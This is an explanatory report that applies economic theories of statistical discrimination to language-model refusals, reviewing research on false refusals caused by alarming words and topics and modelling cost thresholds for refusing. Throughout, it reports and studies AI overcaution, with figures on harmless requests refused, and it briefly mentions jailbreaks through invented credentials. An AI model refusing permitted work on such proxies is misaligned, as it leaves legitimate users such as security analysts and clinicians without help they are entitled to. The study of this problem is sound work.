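# When language models refuse on proxies for harm

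## What a refusal can see, and what statistical discrimination means

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests. Developers train them to do this, and often add separate checks, because some answers would help a person commit a crime or hurt someone. Neither the models nor the checks can observe what a person will do with an answer, so they respond to features that tend to accompany harm, such as certain words, certain topics, a stated purpose, or the kind of account a request comes from. Employers, lenders and police officers face a similar limitation, and since the early 1970s economists have studied how they deal with it under the name "statistical discrimination".

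Suppose two people have the same piece of malware. One is an analyst who found it on a company's server and wants to remove it. The other plans to install it on someone else's server. Both ask a model, "How does this persistence mechanism work?" (Persistence is whatever lets malicious software survive a restart.) *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to show how defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary with different intentions. A model that receives only the question can't treat the two people differently, except by chance. Answering both would help the attacker, while refusing both would leave the analyst with an infected server.

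### Wording, content, use and damage

Arguments about refusals tend to confuse four things. The wording is the text of the request, including anything the asker says about themselves. The content is the information in the answer. The use is what the asker does with that information, and the damage is any harm that results. In the malware case, the wording and content are the same for both people, and only the use differs.

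Wording can also vary while content stays fixed. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's model o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the one that began by demanding to know how to do it. Even when someone uses an answer to attempt harm, the answer may not add to the damage, because the attempt may fail or the attacker may already have had the information. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, allows for this by making the weight given to a possible harm depend partly on whether the information is already freely available.

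A rule against disallowed content therefore already uses content as a stand-in for harm, as OpenAI's change of policy illustrates. Under the older rules, Yuan and colleagues explain, a model refused any request that sought, or too closely resembled, advice on wrongdoing. Under the newer rules, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Judging the content of the answer instead of the wording of the request comes closer to judging harm, but it still requires predicting what an unknown person will do. GPT-5, trained under the newer approach, withheld the firing-circuit figures even from the request that o3 had answered, and pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data sheets. This removes the inconsistency between the two phrasings, but a licensed fireworks technician still gets the same reply as a bomb-maker.

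It is hard to test which of the four a model responds to. If the harmful requests in a test are also more technical or more specific than the harmless ones, a model that reacts to technical language will appear to react to intent. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 matched sets of requests, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one underlying task, and tried to hold topic, specificity and complexity constant. This removes much of the confounding, but the design still varies only the intent expressed in a request's wording. No test of this kind can separate the analyst from the attacker, because their sentences are identical.

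A proxy is a feature of a request or its sender that correlates with harm but is not itself the harm, such as the word "exploit" or an unverified account. A false refusal is the refusal of a request that would have caused no harm. Campbell and colleagues could count false refusals with unusually little ambiguity because their 2,390 requests all came from student teams defending live systems in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 291 of the requests (12.2 per cent), counting vague non-answers, and it is reasonable to treat all of these refusals as false.

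That figure depends on the pool's base rate, which is the share of its requests that are harmful. In the competition the base rate was zero or close to it. Among everyone who asks a public chatbot about malware it is different, and no one outside the companies has a good way of knowing what it is. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to look for the best single way of responding to all of them, which makes a reply more like a policy than a verdict on one person. On this view, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one asker in a million would do harm. Others are fine to help with even if most askers mean harm, because they could do little with the answer or because the remaining askers benefit so much. Deciding whether to refuse therefore requires judging how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as considering the base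 rate.

### The three places a gate can sit

In this report, a gate is whatever decides whether a request gets an answer. It can be an automated check, the model itself, or the vetting of the user's account. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows all three applied to one request, worded the same each time, for working attack code against a published software flaw. On an ordinary account, an automated check could flag the chat and return a notice, or the model could decline to write the code and offer ways to detect the flaw instead. On an account whose owner OpenAI had vetted as a defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack code, a vulnerable server to try it on, and the documentation.

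A model that composes its own refusal has the most text to go on, because it can read the conversation so far and any instructions from the business that deployed it. If those instructions explain that the users are intensive-care staff, a question about drug doses is more plausibly a professional one, and Anthropic wants Claude to take that into account. The model can also give a partial answer. But it has no way to check what it is told. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify who it is talking to, and warns that people invent credentials to jailbreak it, that is, to trick it past its safeguards.

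A safety classifier is a smaller automated system that runs alongside the main model. Anthropic uses classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 to detect requests for certain biology tasks, or harmful outputs. When a classifier flags something, a less capable model takes over the request. A classifier that reads the output can judge the content of the answer, while one that reads only the input must rely on the wording of the request. In both cases, the text is the only evidence the classifier has of how the answer will be used.

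The analyst's malware question fits two categories in Anthropic's published lists of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The lists class malware reverse engineering as benign and persistence as high-risk. Anthropic expects to block high-risk uses until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. It explains that legitimate and harmful uses in this category differ in who does the work and under what authorisation, and a bare question about persistence reveals neither.

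Account rules are meant to supply them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, asks for details of the organisation and the applicant, a description of their security work, and an attestation about their security controls. In return, it relaxes the classifiers, which may otherwise interrupt malware analysis. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, in which an individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. These rules provide much better information about the sender but almost none about the request, since an honest firm can employ a dishonest analyst. Other checks still apply after approval. OpenAI tells approved customers to expect system-level blocks on some requests and refusals by the model on others.

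### Three reasons for treating people differently

Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, define statistical discrimination as a decision-maker's use of observable characteristics as a proxy for unobservable ones that matter to the outcome. The decision-maker may be an employer, a college admissions officer, a health care provider or the police, and the theory assumes no ill will. An employer who wants productive workers but has only a noisy test to go on will estimate productivity more accurately by combining each applicant's score with the average for the applicant's group, giving the average more weight the noisier the test is. Two applicants with the same score but from groups with different averages then get different offers.

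The older explanation, from the economist Gary Becker's 1957 theory, is that some employers dislike contact with a group and will pay to avoid it, regardless of its members' abilities. A note in the Harvard Law Review, *SFFA and the Wrong of Race-Based Statistical Discrimination* (2026), illustrates both explanations with two employers who each pass over the same woman for a man. The first dislikes working with other women, which is taste-based discrimination. The second has no such preference, but has read that women take more leave on average and wants a return on what she spends training people, which is statistical discrimination. The rejected candidate could not tell which kind she had faced.

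The second employer may have her facts wrong. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) call this inaccurate statistical discrimination, in their paper *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*. In one of their examples, an employer has an accurate idea of how productive two groups are in general, but doesn't know that the job applicants from one group are its stronger members. She underrates those applicants because she judges them by the average for their whole group. Her mistake doesn't come from dislike, and accurate information could correct it.

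All three have counterparts among refusals, though the examples here are hypothetical. Suppose that on some service, requests containing the word "payload" are harmful more often than the rest, and the gate is stricter with them by about as much as the difference warrants. That is accurate statistical discrimination. Now suppose a gate tuned on the general public is installed in a tool that only hospital staff can open. If it still refuses questions about maximum doses at the rate that suited the public, the discrimination is inaccurate because the estimate wasn't updated when the pool changed, much as with the employer who misjudged her applicants.

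A gate's refusals are taste-based discrimination when they reflect an aversion to a topic beyond its expected harm. Refusing to discuss a massacre with a historian because somebody at the developer found the subject distasteful would qualify. The category is less clear when a refusal protects the company's reputation. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh damage to Anthropic's reputation, so a refusal that prevents bad press serves a purpose, and a strict reader of Becker might not call it taste. But that purpose has nothing to do with whether the answer would hurt anyone, and the refusal affects the asker just as one based on distaste would.

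For a proxy to count as accurate, *SFFA and the Wrong of Race-Based Statistical Discrimination* requires only that the hidden trait be more likely when the proxy is present than when it is absent. A word that raised the chance of harm from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 would pass, yet refusing everyone who used it would mean 9,998 false refusals for every two harmful requests stopped. For gates, the useful sense is the stricter one, in which the difference in treatment matches the difference in risk. Even then errors remain, because no proxy is perfect. In the same note's example, a person can grow up in Mongolia without becoming fluent in Mongolian.

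Economists usually cite two founding papers on statistical discrimination together, but Fang and Moro stress that the papers treat the origin of group differences differently. Edmund Phelps, in 1972, took a difference between groups as given and worked out how an employer with imperfect information would respond. Kenneth Arrow, in 1973, started from identical groups and showed how employers' beliefs could create a difference. If employers don't expect a group's workers to be skilled, those workers have little reason to acquire skills, and the belief comes true. The distinction matters for policy. In Phelps's model, the employer is responding as well as it can to an existing difference, whereas Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes the result in Arrow's model as an inefficient coordination failure, which different expectations could have avoided.

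### Where hiring is a poor guide

No published work seems to apply this theory to refusals as a whole, so applying it to them relies on an analogy with hiring that is weak in three places.

The "group" may be defined by the words in a request rather than by who sends it. The theory allows for this. Fang and Moro note that people sometimes choose the characteristic that marks them out, as with club membership or language, and Onuchic finds that economic theory does little to explain which traits come to define a group. But defining the group by words changes who is harmed. Someone who asks about malware on Tuesday and soup on Wednesday belongs to the suspect group for one day, which is hard to compare with being turned down for every job because of one's sex. The comparison is closer for someone like a malware analyst, who cannot do a day's work without the suspect words.

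An asker can also reword a request in seconds, an option that a job applicant doesn't have. In OpenAI's example, the notice includes a suggestion to rephrase if the flag seems wrong. Rephrasing makes a false refusal less of a burden for an honest person, but it also makes the proxy less useful because an attacker can rephrase just as quickly. Campbell and colleagues argue that software agents working on their own lose this option and may fail without telling anyone, though a developer can build an agent that rewords the request and tries again. Under an account rule, rewording won't get a person through an identity check.

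Belief is the hardest part of the comparison to carry over to language models. The employer in models of statistical discrimination holds a probability that an applicant is productive, and it makes sense to ask whether that probability is right. A trained language model may hold no such probability. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which of their requests had drawn refusals. Using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, they scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using only the presence of attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation, they scored 0.572. They interpret this to mean that refusals depend on a learned similarity to harmful text rather than an explicit rule about words, but they leave open exactly what that similarity measures.

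Calling such a gate's belief mistaken is therefore shorthand for saying that it refuses as it would if somebody had estimated the risk and got it wrong. Sometimes the people who built the gate do hold a belief about the risk. Anthropic, for example, justifies its list of prohibited uses by a judgement that those capabilities offer attackers far more than they offer defenders, which could be true or false. Where a refusal is only a by-product of training examples, there may be no such claim to check, and it is then harder to tell a false belief from a distaste for the topic.

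## How training ties refusal to wording

Developers mostly use examples to teach a model to refuse. They collect requests that it should turn down, pair each one with a refusal, and train the model until it refuses such requests. The examples don't mark which part of a request makes it harmful, so the model can learn to refuse based on anything the harmful requests have in common, including their vocabulary.

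### From examples to a shortcut

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also mentions making a video and endorsing a product, and it opens with "Can you help me". Training raises the probability of a refusal after the whole request, so it can strengthen the link between refusing and each of those parts.

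A harmless request with the same parts, followed by a proper answer, would weaken the link again. Developers do mix harmless examples into the training data. In the setup that Xue and colleagues study, training minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests with answers)

The loss on an example is larger when the desired reply is less probable, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the harmful examples. The harmless term does little to correct a link between a word and refusal unless some harmless requests contain that word or something close to it. A general collection of everyday instructions will have few requests that mention weapons or poisons.

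Suppose the word "kill" occurs in 50 harmful training requests and in one harmless one, about stopping a frozen computer program. A model that refuses whenever the word appears gets 50 of the 51 examples right, so it has little reason to learn a subtler rule. Once the model is in use, most people who type the word may be programmers. The model would then be applying the base rate of harmful requests in its training set to users whose base rate is much lower, which is a form of inaccurate statistical discrimination. The example is simplified, since a real model responds to combinations of features instead of counting single words.

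Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B on a small set of harmful requests paired with conventional refusals. When they asked it how to blow up a balloon, it replied that it could not provide information on anything that might cause harm or damage.

### Tests made of alarming but harmless prompts

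Researchers usually look for such errors with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The first test set made for this was XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes its 250 safe prompts as hand-written and spread over ten categories. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) explains that XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't score well on the whole set by answering everything. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, has 80,000 machine-written prompts. Among the 32 models tested on it, those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more of the harmless prompts.

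Both sets can show that wording is enough to produce a refusal, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users are refused. The "hard" part of OR-Bench, which many later studies use, consists of prompts selected because models tended to refuse them, so a high refusal rate there is partly a result of the selection. The easier sets have the opposite problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that current commercial models score almost perfectly on them.

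These tests also do not show where the sensitivity came from. Finding the source requires changing the training data and checking whether the refusals change.

### Attaching refusals to a single word

Kim and Kim started with base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet had instruction or safety training. They fine-tuned each one on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. A typical safe reply contains a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They removed one part or the other and kept the requests the same.

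Llama-3.1-8B answered 39 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts after training on replies with both parts, and 71 per cent after training on rationales alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 per cent on one test but rose from 2 to 6 per cent on another, so training on rationales alone may have made the model slightly less safe.

A more direct test of the shortcut used five words that often occur in alarming prompts. Kim and Kim trained five variants of the model on the same 256 harmful requests. For each variant, they included the stock refusal only in replies to requests containing one of the five words, about 51 of the 256, and left the other replies as bare rationales. They then gave every variant 50 new harmless queries for each of the five words. The table shows the percentage that the variants answered.

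| Word in the harmless query | No stock refusals in training | Stock refusals tied to this word | Stock refusals tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80 | 70 | 80–86 |
| kill | 82 | 76 | 80–86 |
| money | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| steal | 64 | 52 | 64–70 |
| shoot | 88 | 72 | 88–90 |

Compared with the model that saw no stock refusals, compliance fell by 6 to 24 points on queries with the chosen word. The 24-point drop overstates the word's effect, because compliance on queries about money also fell by 18 points in each of the other four variants, leaving only 6 points specific to the word. The average drop is about 11 points when each variant is compared with the other four instead.

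Some of the individual effects are tiny, since 6 points is three queries out of 50. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. For every word, the variant with stock refusals tied to that word scores lowest, and only one of the 120 possible ways to match the five variants to the five words would produce that result.

Repetition seems to be part of the reason a stock phrase does so much damage even when the rationale also turns the request down. Kim and Kim also tried opening every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusing, and compliance on XSTest's safe prompts dropped from 71 to 44 per cent. With 15 different refusal phrases instead of one, compliance was 55 per cent. A model can easily predict an identical opening from whatever the harmful requests share, such as alarming vocabulary. A rationale that names the particular danger is harder to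 produce without using the rest of the request. Consistent with this, rationales that named the requested action led to 80 per cent compliance, against 66 per cent for vaguer ones.

Kim and Kim report detailed analyses mainly for Llama-3.1-8B, but the difference between training with and without stock refusals also appeared in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. It is harder to say whether commercial models acquire their refusals in the same way, because their developers use far more elaborate training and don't publish the data.

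### Supplying the missing harmless examples

If the cause is a shortage of harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, adding such requests to the training data should help more than adding unrelated harmless ones. Xue and colleagues made such requests, which they call refusal triggers, from the harmful training data. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request to keep only its harmless events. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. If GPT-4o didn't answer a rewritten request, they repeated the extraction.

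A version of Llama 3 modified to rarely refuse turned down 4 per cent of these triggers. After safety training on the harmful originals mixed with harmless examples, with α at 0.2, it refused 71 per cent. Xue and colleagues then had GPT-4o reword the triggers in three steps. The model still refused 71 per cent of paraphrases that kept every person, object and action. Leaving out one element reduced this to 64 per cent, and leaving out elements freely reduced it to 45 per cent.

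The paraphrases changed the vocabulary but hardly affected the refusals. This suggests that the model had learned to react to the situation in the request more than to its exact words. Campbell and colleagues' results on cyber-defence requests suggest the same. "Wording" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the proxy, which often seems closer to a topic or a scene.

Xue and colleagues then used the triggers as harmless training examples, each paired with a helpful answer. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The table shows the results for the modified Llama 3, in per cent.

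| Outcome | Before safety training | With about 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5 | 57 | 21 |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0 | 96 | 1 |
| Database tasks refused (SQL-1K) | 1 | 99 | 5 |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 17 | 100 | 59 |
| Harmful requests not refused (HEx-PHI) | 85 | 0 | 2 |

The matched examples did far better than the generic ones with about a ninetieth of the data. But the generic result is suspiciously bad. A model just trained on thousands of ordinary instructions and answers shouldn't refuse 96 per cent of school maths problems, and commercial models refuse nowhere near that many, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage over competent practice. The matched examples also left refusals above their starting level on all four harmless tests in the table, although the paper's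 text describes them as below it.

Xue and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, because it changed only how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones. With closely matched examples, the model refused 21 per cent of everyday requests. With looser rewordings it refused 55 per cent, and with the loosest version 60 per cent. But with the closely matched examples, the model also failed to refuse 8 per cent of the requests on one harmful test, compared with 3 or 4 per cent with the looser ones.

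A related remedy works without the original harmful data. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 16,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous, covering 44 safety topics. One language model wrote candidate prompts and another tried to judge whether they were actually unsafe. They kept a prompt only if at least one model from a test pool refused it and a final check found it harmless. The training answers explain the safe and unsafe readings of the prompt, help with the safe one, and advise caution about the other.

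Adding 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 ordinary ones raised Llama-3 8B's share of useful replies (full answers, or partial ones that leave out anything harmful) from 57 to 99 per cent on *FalseReject*'s own test. On the hard OR-Bench prompts the share rose from 45 to 65 per cent, and the model handled harmful requests no worse than before. The improvement was about twice as large on prompts from the same source as the training examples, which is consistent with harmless examples mainly correcting refusals of similar requests. If so, a developer has to guess in advance which harmless requests will seem harmful.

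### Changing one word in a prompt

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, edited prompts instead of training data. They studied eight open models from four families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. For each model, they took harmless OR-Bench prompts that it refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model.

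As a control, they also replaced a word that had little influence, which changed refusals by at most 2 points, a difference they couldn't distinguish from zero. The control matters because the models had already refused these prompts. A model that refuses at random some of the time would answer a few of them on a second attempt, and almost any edit might disturb a borderline decision. Either effect would also have lowered refusals in the control, so neither can explain a drop of 28 points.

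Adding a single alarming word can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. One of the eight models almost never refused the original prompts, but it refused them 37 percentage points more often with an alarming word attached than with a neutral one. In nearly all of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model misreading the request, and a careful human might hesitate over the same sentence.

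The models also differed in which words affected them. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita ranked words by their effect inside each of eight models. The correlations between their main test model's ranking and the other seven ranged from 0.36 to 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order. How often a word accompanies harm doesn't depend on which model receives it, so rankings that tracked real risk ought to agree closely. Noise explains some of the disagreement, since seven of the rankings rest on only eight prompts each. Still, with differences this large, the models' sensitivities are probably not all accurate proxies for harm.

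This evidence has two gaps. Language models, not people, judged whether each synonym preserved the meaning of the prompt, and none of the experiments shows that safety training created the sensitivity. Kim and Kim's keyword test does show training creating such a sensitivity, but in a different model and with a much smaller dataset than developers use.

### Harm first, wording second

Refusal can depend on harm as well as vocabulary. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied the open model OLMo-3 using 42 matched pairs of requests. It copied part of the model's internal activity from one request in a pair into its processing of the other, then measured how much of the difference in refusal carried over. Refusal followed a single internal signal of harm, while the model's moral judgements drew on a wider set of features. A simple reaction to alarming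 words wouldn't explain this well.

The same study supports the idea that refusal is largely a product of later training. The internal direction that separates refused from answered requests in the finished OLMo-3 had a similarity of 0.16 to its counterpart in the base model, on a scale where 1 means identical. The features that represent moral content changed much less, with a similarity of 0.76. However, the test of what triggers refusal covered only OLMo-3, and a less thorough check on Llama suggested that refusal there draws on broader moral content.

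A model's signal of harm can be wrong, and other things can also produce a refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that harmfulness and refusal correspond to distinct directions inside a model. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction can make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing its assessment of harm. According to the researchers' summary of the work, a model may also internally class an instruction as harmless and still refuse it.

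This suggests that the economists' categories apply to language models better than they seemed to. If an alarming word raises the harm signal for a harmless request, the error resembles the mistaken belief about risk in inaccurate statistical discrimination. If the word triggers a refusal while the harm signal stays low, the refusal looks more like taste-based discrimination. The analogy is loose, and we don't yet know how false refusals divide between the two. The division matters because better information about risk would correct only the refusals that come from a mistaken belief.

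To compare the influence of harm and wording directly, a study has to test both harmful and harmless requests, each in alarming and plain versions. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a paper mainly about a jailbreak, includes such a test. It found that refusal depended more on harm than on wording, although alarming words raised refusals of harmless prompts from 8 to 59 per cent in one model. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that grammar also has some influence. The sentence forms that drew the most refusals of harmful requests also drew the most false refusals, although a harm signal could sustain refusal without those forms.

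These results are consistent with each other if harm is usually enough to produce a refusal. The model would then refuse a plainly harmful request with or without alarming words. Those words can make more difference when the request is harmless, so the model's reliance on wording mostly affects people who meant no harm.

### How much depends on the model

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The versions differed only in the target, which was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen or a tightly controlled toxin. The models' refusal rates over the whole set ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent, so no general statement about how language models treat biological vocabulary would be true of all of them.

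A high refusal rate did not mean that a model told risk levels apart well. Grok 4.20 separated them best, scoring 0.787 on an index where 0 is no separation and 1 is perfect separation, but it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Almost all refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests that a check outside the model produced many of them. The way a model learns from examples wouldn't explain those refusals.

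Even this careful design can't fully separate harm from wording. The riskier versions are the ones that name a regulated organism or toxin, and the name is itself a proxy for harm, since a protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote. A model that reacted only to the names could score very well.

Jordan's experiments with commercial models in August 2026 suggest that topic alone explains few of their refusals. Leaving out prompts from harmful-request test sets, Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or text to send. Rewriting each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic ended the refusals in 263 cases. The rewritten requests presumably kept much of the topic's vocabulary too, so these models were responding largely to the kind of answer the user wanted, which is still a proxy for harm but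 a better one than topic.

There is therefore strong evidence that wording causes false refusals in small open models, especially on harmless prompts that already look suspicious. Even among those models, the effect of changing one word ranged from slight to large. The evidence for the leading commercial models is thinner and points to a weaker effect, but nobody outside the companies can repeat Kim and Kim's training experiment on them. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita point out that the synonym test needs only a model's replies, which would make it easier to repeat, though they did not run it on any closed model.

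## When refusing on a proxy is efficient

A model that refuses requests because of alarming wording will turn away some people who meant no harm and stop some who did. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are, how closely the wording tracks them, and how bad it is to refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one. An efficient rule minimizes the total harm from these mistakes, given the available information. It may still be unfair, because the total doesn't reflect how that harm is distributed.

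### The threshold

Suppose a gate has only two options, answering and refusing. Answering a harmful request costs H, refusing a harmless one costs F, and correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability that a request with a given feature is harmful. The expected cost of answering is then p × H, and the expected cost of refusing is (1 − p) × F. Refusing is cheaper when

p × H > (1 − p) × F

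Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × H gives

p / (1 − p) > F / H

The left side is the odds of harm. The right side is 1 divided by the cost ratio, since the cost ratio is H divided by F. If answering one harmful request is as bad as refusing 100 harmless ones, the gate should refuse once the odds of harm exceed 1 to 100.

The rule is much older than chatbots. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated the general principle for machine learning, which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost given the probabilities. Medical statisticians use the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. A risk of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad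 as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* does the reverse calculation, converting a ratio of 4 to a threshold of 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. Likewise, a gate with a cost ratio of R should refuse when p is above 1/(R + 1).

The patient has one advantage over a gate's designers because he suffers from both kinds of mistake and can compare them himself. A gate's mistakes affect either a harmless asker or the victim of a harmful one, and neither can decide for both people how to weigh one mistake against the other.

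### Ten thousand requests

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful. Alarming wording appears in 80 of the harmful requests and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

| Requests | Harmful | Harmless | Odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With alarming wording | 80 | 990 | about 1 to 12 |
| Without alarming wording | 20 | 8,910 | about 1 to 446 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 1 to 99 |

The bottom row is the base rate, 1 per cent, written as odds. Reading the request changes those odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful requests with the feature divided by the share of harmless requests with it:

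odds given the feature = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio

Alarming wording appears in 80 per cent of the harmful requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the prior odds of harm, 1 to 99, by 8 gives 8 to 99, or 80 to 990. The absence of alarming wording has a likelihood ratio of 20 per cent divided by 90 per cent, or about 0.22, which lowers the prior odds to 20 to 8,910.

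The best policy now depends only on how many times worse it is to answer a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one. If that ratio is below about 12, the gate should answer every request, because even alarming wording doesn't make harm likely enough to justify a refusal. If it is above about 446, the gate should refuse every request, because even those without alarming wording are too risky. Between those two figures, the gate should refuse only the requests with alarming wording. The next table shows the total loss from each policy, counting one false refusal as one unit.

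| Policy | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Cost at ratio 10 | Cost at ratio 100 | Cost at ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Refuse on wording | 20 | 990 | 1,190 | 2,990 | 20,990 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

At a ratio of 100, refusing on the wording leads to less than a third of the loss of either alternative. Yet 990 of the 1,070 requests that the gate refuses, or 93 per cent, are harmless. A high share of false refusals therefore doesn't by itself show that a gate is too strict.

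At a ratio of 10, the gate should ignore the wording, even though the odds of harm are 36 times higher with it than without it.

The range of cost ratios in which the wording gate is best also spans a factor of 36. A weaker proxy would have a narrower range, and a lower base rate would move the whole range upwards. Nobody knows the cost ratio exactly, but with a proxy this strong a rough guess may be enough. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* deals with the same uncertainty by calculating a test's net benefit over many possible thresholds. Net benefit is the number of correct detections minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by the odds at the threshold, all divided by the number of cases. At a cost ratio of 100, the wording gate scores 80 − 990/100, or 70.1, before that division, about the same as a gate that stopped 70 harmful requests and never refused a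 harmless one. Refusing everything scores 100 − 9,900/100, or 1.

All of this assumes that every harmful request would do equal harm if answered. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) makes a similar assumption about violent crime in its analysis of which defendants to detain before trial. It shows that, without fairness constraints, the best rule applies the same risk threshold to every group, though group membership can still affect the estimate of a person's risk.

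For gates, the equivalent result is that two topics should have different thresholds only if they differ in the ratio of the harm from answering a malicious question to the harm from refusing a legitimate one. Refusing questions about malware at odds of 1 to 500 and questions about explosives at odds of 1 to 50 is efficient if this ratio is ten times higher for malware than for explosives. Otherwise, relaxing one threshold and tightening the other could reduce the total harm from both kinds of error.

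### How much the pool matters

Real base rates can be far lower than 1 per cent. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.002 per cent of them, or one in 50,000, contained requests that broke the company's election-integrity rules. If alarming wording had the same likelihood ratio of 8 in that pool, it would raise the odds of a violation only to about 1 to 6,250. Refusing on it would be efficient only if answering a harmful request were more than 6,250 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

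But a gate for election misuse can be limited to conversations about elections or voting, which were only about 0.51 per cent of the total. If all the violations were among them, about one in 250 of these conversations was a violation, and the same wording would raise the odds of a violation to about 1 to 32. If a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, those odds would justify refusing on the wording, though not refusing the whole topic.

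These figures are too rough to use for setting a threshold. In a sample of 250,000, 0.002 per cent is only five conversations, and breaking a company's rules is not the same as doing harm. But the figures do show how much a filter's efficiency can depend on where it is applied. A filter that is wasteful across a whole chat service might be worthwhile on one topic. The reverse can also happen. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, nearly everyone was a legitimate defender, so almost no cost ratio would have justified refusing them.

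### When the answer is available elsewhere

A refusal prevents only the additional harm that an answer would make possible, which is less than the full harm if an attacker can get the same information from a textbook or another model. Suppose refusals prevent a tenth of the harm. In the example, the loss from answering a harmful request then falls from 100 times the loss from refusing a harmless one to 10 times. The wording gate does better than answering everything only when this ratio is above about 12. At a ratio of 10, the total loss is 1,000 if the model answers everything and 1,190 if it refuses on the wording. For the gate to break even, refusals would have to prevent about 12 per cent of the harm.

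This calculation leaves F unchanged, which is a strong assumption. Harmless askers can look elsewhere too, and if they find what they need, a false refusal costs them less. The full adjustment is

effective cost ratio = cost ratio × (share of the harm that refusing prevents / share of the answer's value that a harmless asker loses)

If refusals prevent a tenth of the harm and deprive harmless askers of a tenth of the answer's value, the effective ratio goes back to 100. Easy availability therefore only counts against refusing if harmful askers are better at finding substitutes than harmless ones. That seems likely when the harmful asker is a determined attacker and the harmless one is a mildly curious member of the public, but less likely when the attacker is unskilled and the harmless asker is a chemist who owns the right handbook.

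Availability also depends on what other developers do. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker who gets a refusal from one will try the other. While the second company answers, a refusal by the first prevents nothing, so the first may as well answer too. The second can reason the same way. Each company is right about its own effect, but both end up answering, even if everyone would be better off if both refused. Models that anyone can download create a similar problem, except that companies can't later agree to withdraw them.

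### Deciding for everyone who sends the same message

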